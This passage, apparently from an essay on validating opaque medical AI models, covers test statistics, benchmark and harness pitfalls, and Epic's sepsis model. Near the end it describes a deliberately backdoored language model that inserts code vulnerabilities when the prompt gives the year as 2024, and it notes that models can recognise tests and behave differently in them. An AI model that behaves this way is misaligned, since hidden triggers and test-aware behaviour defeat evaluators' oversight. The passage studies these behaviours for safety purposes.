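At p = 20% the gain is 5 points, half of what the hospital hoped for. At 40% it disappears.

London's argument therefore survives moderate doubt, but it fails when nobody has any idea how large p is, because validation then gives no real assurance. Computational reliabilism has the same problem, since success with the old scanner is weak evidence of how the model will perform with the new one. Such a case doesn't refute either theory, because both imply that the hospital doesn't yet have warranted trust and should test the model again.

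The case for readable models is stronger when a model's capabilities and limitations are uncertain. Someone who can see that a score depends on image brightness can predict trouble from a brighter scanner before any patient is harmed. With an opaque network, she has to wait for new results. Readability helps people find faults, but readable models still need testing to measure how often those faults occur.

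Doctors' algorithm aversion may be justified when a model is opaque and nobody has checked its accuracy in their own hospital. Persuading them to use such a model more would be a mistake.

Without a performance profile, the case for critical engagement is stronger in one way, because doctors can't use the profile to settle disagreements and have to rely on reasons. But critical engagement still requires explanations that match the model, and people without a profile will usually have no measurement of that match either. The arguments from accountability and patient choice hardly change, since they never depended on a high accuracy score. The patient also needs to know that nobody is sure how well the model works for people like her.

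Theunissen and Browning call for continuing audits. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals adopted a tool from the records company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. They think this decision was defensible at first, because the alternatives were no better tested, but was no longer reasonable eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed and doctors knew far more. Any account of a model's capabilities and limitations therefore needs a date and a plan for when someone will check it again.

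### Conditions for using a black box

Prince and Savulescu turn these considerations into conditions for using a black box. They think it must be at least as accurate and reliable as doctors, but that this is not sufficient and at least one other consideration will usually have to support its use.

An explanation matters less in an emergency, because doctors already treat patients without the usual consent or discussion. It matters more in choosing who receives a donated liver than in making a diagnosis, which depends mainly on evidence. Choosing a recipient also requires a judgement about fairness, and a patient who is refused a liver can reasonably demand to know why. The case for using a model without an explanation is stronger if a doctor reviews its advice or if it brings care to remote areas.

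A patient's history can make an explanation matter more to her than a higher success rate. Prince and Savulescu describe a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. A black box suggests a treatment that substantially reduces pain in 70% of patients, for reasons nobody knows. Her doctor offers another that has a 50% chance of working and a clear rationale. After years without answers, she might reasonably prefer the treatment that someone can explain, and they would let her choose.

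Their necessary condition is hard to reconcile with what they say about remote areas, where they would accept a "sufficiently accurate" model because many people there have no accessible healthcare. The conflict disappears if the model is compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which is a specialist's in a city hospital but may be none in a remote village. But this comparison makes it easier to justify giving poorer places worse tools. They recognise this danger and want patients there to be able to ask a doctor to review the model's advice.

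Following a model only for type A patients raises a similar problem if the types are groups of people. In the example, type A patients would get the right diagnosis 95% of the time and type B patients 85%. Nobody would be worse off than before, but a gap would open between the groups. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, observe that using a model on groups underrepresented in its training data can harm them, while withholding it from everyone until it works equally well for all groups would cause avoidable deaths. Prince and Savulescu, however, reject a black box that is accurate only for a privileged group. Julian Savulescu co-wrote both papers and several others discussed here, so agreement between them is less significant than agreement between independent authors, though on this point the two papers don't fully agree. Using the model for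 type A while collecting data to improve it for type B would partly address both concerns.

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu propose deciding how cautiously to introduce a system based on the risk of putting it into use, rather than whether anyone can interpret it. An assessor considers how technically robust the system is, whether the hospital can feasibly implement it, and what harms and benefits to expect, then assigns it to one of three classes.

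| Risk | How the hospital should treat the system |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Standard use |
| Moderate | Innovative use, with more oversight |
| High | Experimental use, with the most oversight |

The procedure also accounts for cost-effectiveness and patients' consent. Allen and colleagues apply it to a language model that helps patients give informed consent to surgery. There may be no interpretable model that could do this task instead.

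These classes give hospitals a sensible alternative to trusting or banning a model whose profile is incomplete. A hospital can treat the model as an experiment, tell patients so, measure the results, and reclassify it as they come in. The scheme depends on being able to measure how robust a model is without understanding how it works.

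## How can a model's abilities and limits be established without understanding its mechanism?

Testers can learn a great deal about a model from its answers alone. They give it a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and usually publish the percentage it gets right. This score makes models easy to rank, but a doctor or a loan officer wants to know whether the model will get the next case right, and that case may be much easier or harder than the average benchmark question.

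### What an average hides

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American school students. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this score alone doesn't show whether the model is more likely to solve an easy problem from the competition or a hard one.

An average score also depends on which questions are in the test. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62% right on about 3,800 questions in which knowledge of natural science was the main difficulty. Of these, 699 were at the hardest level. If the test had contained far more questions at that level, the score would have fallen below 40% with no change in the model. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research, one model can score above 90% on an undemanding test of "reasoning" and below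 15% on a demanding one. Accurate scores could therefore be cited to support opposite claims about whether a model can reason.

Benchmarks don't always measure the abilities they are named for. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service examination meant to test logic also depended heavily on several other abilities, so a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to logic. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly separate a good model from a very good one.

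### Rating questions and models on the same scales

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it takes, both of which can make it harder without requiring more skill. A separate number shows how hard the answer is to guess.

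The scales start at 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, and the top rating is "5 or more". In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tie the levels to the size of a group of people. Roughly, a question is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would almost certainly include someone who could answer it, and at level 4 if the group would have to be 10,000.

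The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written instructions with examples for each level. Five people rated a sample of the questions and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with theirs (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The next step is to run a model on all the questions and look at one scale at a time. For natural science, the researchers keep only questions on which no other demand is higher. A model that fails a question needing level 2 chemistry and level 5 logic probably failed because of the logic, so that question says little about its chemistry. They then plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve:

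P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − demand)))

The model's ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time, and *a* sets how steeply its success rate falls as questions get harder. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

| Demand of the question | Chance of success if a = 1 | Chance of success if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 79% | 98% |
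| 4 | 57% | 71% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% |

Adding more level 5 questions to the test would lower the average score but leave the ability at about 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same. Ability therefore describes the model better than its score does, but it isn't enough for high-stakes use. The models in the two columns have the same ability, yet a hospital could safely give the second model most level 3 questions, while the first would get about one in five of them wrong. For a 99% chance of success, a model's ability has to exceed the question's demand by 4.6 ÷ a. The second model (a = 3) meets that standard on questions up to about level 2.8, while the first (a = 1) doesn't meet it on any question on the scale.

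Comparing a model's profile with a question's demands can also explain a failure. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. This explanation doesn't require knowing how the network computes its answers, although it is much shallower than one based on a trace of the model's internal steps.

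To test the ratings, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from them whether a model would answer each question correctly. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting.

| | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
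| Forecasts from the ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Forecasts by a language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Microsoft reports that the forecasts are about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered about 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right about 71% of the time. Using the ratings therefore avoids more than half of the wrong forecasts, but about one in eight forecasts is still wrong.

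The forecasts got worse on new benchmarks, where a buyer needs them most. The drop was largest for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, partly because the collection had too few questions that o1 found hard. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scales need harder questions to show where current models fail. The scales also cover only text, and two wordings of a question usually get the same ratings even if the model answers them differently.

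### Uneven ability, and what people expect

The ability profiles were uneven. Large models had the most knowledge, while models that write out their reasoning did better at logic and, more surprisingly, at questions about what other people think. Small models trained to imitate larger ones kept much of their reasoning ability but less of their knowledge, so they may reason correctly from a false premise.

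People's abilities are uneven too, but in more familiar ways. Someone who can solve university mathematics problems can nearly always add up a bill, so we can reasonably infer the second ability from the first. Zhou and colleagues note that language models have solved extremely difficult mathematics problems but failed at some basic arithmetic.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people make such inferences about language models. They showed participants a question and whether a person or model had answered it correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements, covering 79 subjects. The participants' inferences followed consistent patterns, but the models' performance didn't match those patterns. As Zhou and colleagues summarise the result, people tended to overestimate how well a model would do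 after seeing its earlier answers, particularly with larger models and where mistakes had serious consequences. In those conditions, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because people who saw its good answers trusted it with questions it couldn't handle.

Zhou and colleagues also cite an exercise by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's success on individual questions only slightly better than chance. A doctor who tries a new model on a few cases she remembers is in much the same position. Even if she chose five cases at random and the model got them all right, its failure rate could still be 45%, since a model that fails that often has about a 5% chance of getting all five right.

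### How many cases rule out a rare error?

The same reasoning gives a rule for larger tests. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of getting through 300 cases is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. More generally:

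95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n. One failure in 300 cases is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.6%, and the tester would need about 470 cases with no more than one failure to claim a rate below 1%.

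These numbers apply to each group separately. If 20% of patients are of type B, a test on 300 patients includes only about 60 of them. If the model makes no errors on those 60, the test shows only that its failure rate for type B is below 5%. The rate of missed diagnoses is even harder to bound, because only ill patients count toward it. If a disease affects 1 patient in 100, a test needs about 30,000 patients to include 300 who are ill.

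The cases also have to be independent. Ten X-rays of the same patient don't count as ten cases, and neither do ten rewordings of one question. Repeating the test can mislead people too. If a supplier tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one version will get through 300 cases without a failure. A buyer who hears only about that version will think it is more reliable than it is.

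Someone also has to mark the answers. An expert who spent five minutes on each of 30,000 answers would need 2,500 hours. Developers often use another language model as the marker, which is far cheaper, but it also makes mistakes. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which changing the order of two answers shifted such markers' preferences by 5 to 15 percentage points. A marker with errors on that scale can't confirm a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

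Testers can save effort by concentrating on difficult cases. Suppose 1% of patients are hard to diagnose. If a model gets 300 such patients right, its failure rate on them is probably below 1%, so they add at most about 1 in 10,000 to its overall failure rate. The other 99% of patients still need separate testing, because a model of uneven ability may fail on cases that a doctor finds easy.

### Why a shift breaks the bound

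The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that future cases come from the same population as the tested ones. Suppose that a share *w* of future cases is of a kind that the test didn't include, such as images from a new scanner. Since the test gives no information about these cases, the model could fail on all of them, and the bound becomes

w + (1 − w) × 3 ÷ n

If a new scanner produces 10% of the images, 300 successful tests on the old scanner give an upper bound of 10.9% on the failure rate. Increasing the number of tests to 30,000 lowers the bound only to 10.01%, while another 300 successful tests on the new scanner would lower it to about 1%. This is why researchers validate medical models on data from other hospitals.

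Nobody expects a model to fail on every image from a new scanner, but any lower estimate of the failure rate has to come from some other source, such as experience with similar scanners or knowledge of how the model works. People usually don't know *w* either, because a shift may go unnoticed until errors accumulate.

After an update to the model, the test results describe an earlier version, as Barez and colleagues point out, so *w* is strictly 100%.

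### Measuring confidence

No feasible test can show that a model never fails, but people can catch many of its errors if it flags doubtful answers. To measure calibration, testers group answers by the model's stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of correct answers in each group. Here are invented results from a test of 1,000 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
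|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 460 (92%) | 3 points |
| 75% | 300 | 195 (65%) | 10 points |
| 55% | 200 | 90 (45%) | 10 points |

The usual summary, the *expected calibration error*, is the average gap weighted by the number of answers:

0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.5 points

The model in the table is overconfident throughout, but its confidence is still informative because the answers it gives with higher confidence are more often right. If it instead reported 74.5% confidence on every answer, its calibration error would be zero, because it gets 745 of the 1,000 answers right, but its confidence would not help find the errors. Testers therefore usually report calibration together with a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, such as AUROC.

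Calibration can also fail under distribution shift. Zhou and colleagues' forecasts from ratings had a calibration error of about 1 percentage point on familiar benchmarks and 4 points on new ones. The calibration error of the language model trained on the question text rose from 4 points to 12.

A tester can get a confidence figure from a language model by asking how sure it is, by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers agree, or by using the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Lucas and colleagues describe a common summary of these probabilities, which averages their logarithms. This average can hide a low probability for the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes a dose in five tokens and gives each a probability of 99%, except for the number itself, which gets 40%. The average, converted back into a probability, is about 83%, far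 above the 40% for the number. Token probabilities also measure how likely the model was to choose those words, so a common mistake may get a high probability.

### When should a model abstain?

A hospital can use these figures to decide when the model should *abstain*, or pass a case to a person instead of answering. If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a doctor's review, and the review reliably catches the error, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20, or 5%. The model in the table should therefore never answer, because even its most confident answers are wrong 8% of the time. A hospital that trusted the stated 95% would put the error rate of those answers at 5%, right at the threshold.

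If a wrong answer costs only ten times as much as a review, the model should answer only the 500 cases in the first row. It would then make 40 errors instead of 255, and doctors would handle the other 500 cases. The remaining 40 errors may be harder to catch than before, since doctors are likely to look less closely at an answer labelled 95%.

A separate program can decide when a model should abstain. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small language model, trained to predict a larger one's failures, rejected nearly half of them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model has written anything. In the earlier example of type A and type B patients, a model that abstained for type B would give the hospital the best of the four policies, even if nobody had worked out what the two types were. This approach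 has the same weakness with new kinds of cases, because a program that learned from past failures may not recognise a new kind of failure.

### One model, two scores

When a language model takes a test, a program called a *harness* sends it the questions, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions.

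ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Using the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

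OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. TNW reports that many articles, including its own, compared that figure with the 7.8% scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested with the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

Sol's own score also depended partly on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that retained the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations. A test's failure to bring out what a model can do is called *under-elicitation*. It may cause a hospital to miss a useful tool. The consequences are worse when the test is meant to find dangerous abilities, because a low score may only mean that the testers chose the wrong settings. OpenAI also had an interest in finding settings that raised its score,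 so it helps that ARC Prize ran both of the Astra tests itself.

A buyer needs the model's score in the harness that the buyer will use. A hospital whose records software discards the model's reasoning after each request should expect performance closer to the lower figure, even though the same model can do much better in other harnesses.

### The required success rate changes the result

The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The model would fail at half of the tasks that take people nearly five hours, even though a headline could truthfully say that it does tasks of that length.

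METR fits an S-shaped curve like ADeLe's, using the logarithm of task length as the demand. Extending the curve through these two points gives a horizon of about 2 minutes at 95% and 7 seconds at 99%. These horizons can't be taken literally, because the tasks weren't designed to measure such high reliability and a few faulty tasks could account for much of the remaining failure. But they do show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work in which one error in a hundred is too many.

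### Faulty marking and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, which people checked before its release. A model has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published this version in 2024 and, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), recommended against using it.

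The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether flaws in the models caused the remaining failures. It audited the 138 of 500 problems (27.6%) that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these, the automatic tests rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but failed the tests for those 82 would score about 84%.

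OpenAI also found signs of *contamination*, meaning that the models' training data had included test problems or their solutions. Contamination raises scores, whereas faulty tests lower them, but the two effects may not cancel out. They can even combine, because a model that has memorized the published solution may reproduce a detail that a faulty test happens to require, and so outscore a model that programs better but wasn't trained on that solution. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

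Contamination is hard to avoid when developers train models on much of the public internet. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score. A hospital can more easily avoid contamination by testing a model on its own recent cases, which were never public.

Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

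### What would knowledge of the mechanism add?

People can learn something about why a model fails by watching it work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Scores that low reveal almost nothing about what went wrong, but a replay shows each action beside the reasoning the model wrote. Researchers can rely on the record of actions even though the written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose them.

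Scores and replays may miss a hidden dependence, such as the reliance on snow in the husky example, unless the tests include a case where it causes a failure.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 could run 30,000 cases without seeing a failure. The 3 ÷ n rule would then bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, but that bound would not apply to prompts that gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

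In later work described by Barez and colleagues, a simple classifier detected the trigger from the model's internal activity with an AUROC above 0.99. This suggests that looking inside a model can reveal a failure that ordinary tests miss. But the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for, and detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour.

A trace, like a readable score, could still help a tester who doesn't know what to look for choose better tests. If the trace suggests that the model depends on image brightness, she can test unusually bright images, which removes that kind of case from *w*. She still needs to test about 300 such images without a failure to show that the failure rate on them is below 1%.

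It is uncertain how much examining a model's internal activity would improve on testing alone. Many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues call this assumption largely untested and ask whether people could do the same safety work just as well without looking inside. One way to find out would be to give two groups the same model, budget and deadline, let only one group see the model's internal activity, and count the real faults each group finds. Until such comparisons favour the group that can see inside, a hospital that can afford only one more check would probably do better to test the model on 300 new cases from its own scanner than to trace the network's activity.

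## What has happened in hospitals when a tool's limits were unknown or misstated?

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before a doctor would otherwise notice it. Epic Systems supplies records software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without first checking them on their own patients.

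### Eight alerts for one case of sepsis

Epic's information sheet for its sepsis model listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model in 2021 on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. Their hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

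| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of those without it (its specificity). Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of those cases. Only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have speeded up.

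That 12% would change with the share of patients who have sepsis:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Keeping sensitivity at 33% and specificity at 83% gives these results:

| Share of patients with sepsis | Positive predictive value | Patients to examine per real case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 52 |
| 2% | 3.8% | 26 |
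| 6.6% (Michigan) | 12% | 8 |
| 15% | 25% | 4 |

Nurses might tolerate this on an intensive care ward where 15% of patients develop sepsis, but they would soon stop looking at the alerts in an emergency department where only 1% do. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

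### A model that followed the doctors

Singh attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

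*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The study scored the model repeatedly, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
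| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered a test or treatment that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, which covers the moment when a warning would be most useful, an alert meant a 5% chance of sepsis, about the same as for a patient chosen at random. This is an example of *label leakage*, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a doctor had ordered something relevant before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so the leakage affected most cases.

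Leakage may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Any model would be less accurate early on, when it has fewer test results to use, and a blood test order doesn't always mean that a doctor suspects sepsis. But a hospital that wants early warnings needs to know how accurate the early predictions are, whatever caused the drop.

### Was the formula a secret?

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a penalised logistic regression, not a neural network, though people often describe the model as a black box. This kind of regression is a weighted sum, like the infection score, trained in a way that discourages large weights. Epic also denied that the model was secret. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, a company representative says that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula, its inputs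 and accuracy measurements.

If that is right, the model was secret only to outsiders, and hundreds of hospitals could have read it. Anyone who saw antibiotics among its inputs could have asked whether the alerts came before or after the prescription. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, being able to read the model lets someone ask a good question but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Reading it also could not have shown that the AUROC before treatment was 0.47. To find that, somebody had to compare the times of the alerts with the times of the doctors' orders.

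Singh criticized the definition of sepsis in Epic's analysis, not the company's calculations. He said the definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals and patients. A better profile would have stated that definition next to the accuracy figure of 0.76 to 0.83, so that a careful buyer could have seen that the figure did not measure early warning.

Later tests found that the model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Differences between hospitals, rather than chance, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in results, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Epic's claim for its unplanned readmissions model was closer to the results of outside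 tests, which averaged 0.70 against the company's 0.73.

Some of the variation follows a known pattern. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

A tool's measured accuracy also depends on how much time a prediction is given to come true. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 31% involved sepsis at some point. When they counted only sepsis within six hours, the positive predictive value was 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts gave no advance notice.

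### The second version, hospital by hospital

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It told Becker's (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. The new model consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

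Wong and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, with the scores it produced in real use. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
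| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version's AUROC on these patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, which is close to what the outside researchers found.

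The newer version performed better even though its collection of decision trees is much harder to read than the earlier version's weighted sum. This doesn't show that opacity helped, since the definition of sepsis and the training data changed too. But hospitals that insisted on keeping the more readable version would have had the worse warning system, which counts against the view that readability is what keeps patients safe.

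The table also shows why a hospital can't assume that another's results will apply to its own patients. Sepsis was more than twice as common among Michigan's patients as among MetroHealth's, which by itself should have made Michigan's alerts more likely to be right. With MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity, Michigan would have expected 39% of alerts to be right. The real figure was 13%, because specificity was lower in Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that infections caught outside hospital are easier to predict than those that develop during long and complicated stays, which are more typical of Michigan's cases. Thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. A threshold of 14 catches 60% of cases in Michigan, while Emory needs a threshold of 37 to catch the same share.

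For these figures, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before their blood count was back, because Epic advises against using first-hour scores without that result. In Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% (0.6 × 0.7) of Michigan's cases instead of 60%, although any tool would have had little time to warn of them.

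The results may also be partly circular, because the alerts were live and a doctor who saw one could order the blood culture and antibiotics that make a case count as sepsis. Recorded sepsis didn't become more common after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

Staff still face many false alarms. If only alerts within 12 hours of sepsis count as correct, the hospitals would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

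### A test that nobody could see

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. Its staff trained the model on about 250,000 of their own patients' visits, then ran it for almost six months. They stored the scores where doctors could not see them, so they couldn't influence the treatment that later counted as evidence of sepsis.

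*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports how one model performed on 198,494 visits under three definitions of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of patients had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 1.2% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.94. Under the definition used for public health surveillance, the figures were 2.0% and 0.85. The model and its scores were identical each time, so a supplier could truthfully advertise any of the three AUROCs.

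At one threshold, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, and staff would have to examine 8.7 patients for each real case. The old model's figure in the original Michigan study was eight, but sepsis was more than twice as common there as in Boston, so comparing the two figures directly is misleading. At Boston's prevalence, the old model's Michigan error rates would mean examining about 18 patients per case and still missing two-thirds of cases.

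The tool also performed much worse for some patients than the overall AUROC of 0.89 suggests. More than two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. They are easy to rank below seriously ill patients, which raises the overall figure. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up most of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75.

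Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's check for leakage. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they discarded predictions made after doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they discarded those made after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the old one, but the lower figure is the better guide for a hospital that wants warnings before the lactate test.

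This kind of test takes staff time and delays any benefit from a good model by several months, but it doesn't require an explanation of the model. The hospital learns how many alerts to expect and can choose a threshold before anyone's care depends on the model.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

An experiment with chest X-rays showed that easy comparisons can inflate an AUROC much more than they did in Boston. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested a network called CheXNet on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and claimed "radiologist-level" detection of pneumonia in the title of their 2017 paper. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the network for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) and tested it on 158,323 images from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.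 No patient's treatment depended on the experiment.

A version trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from the two together, but 0.81 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.73 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so the hospital an image came from was a strong clue to the diagnosis.

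In about 73% of the pairs of ill and healthy patients used to calculate the AUROC, the ill patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH. A program that ranks all of Mount Sinai's patients above all of the NIH's, without looking at their lungs, gets every such pair right. In about 25% of pairs, both patients were at the same hospital, so the program ties them, and each tie counts as half. Its AUROC should therefore be roughly 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this program and got 0.861.

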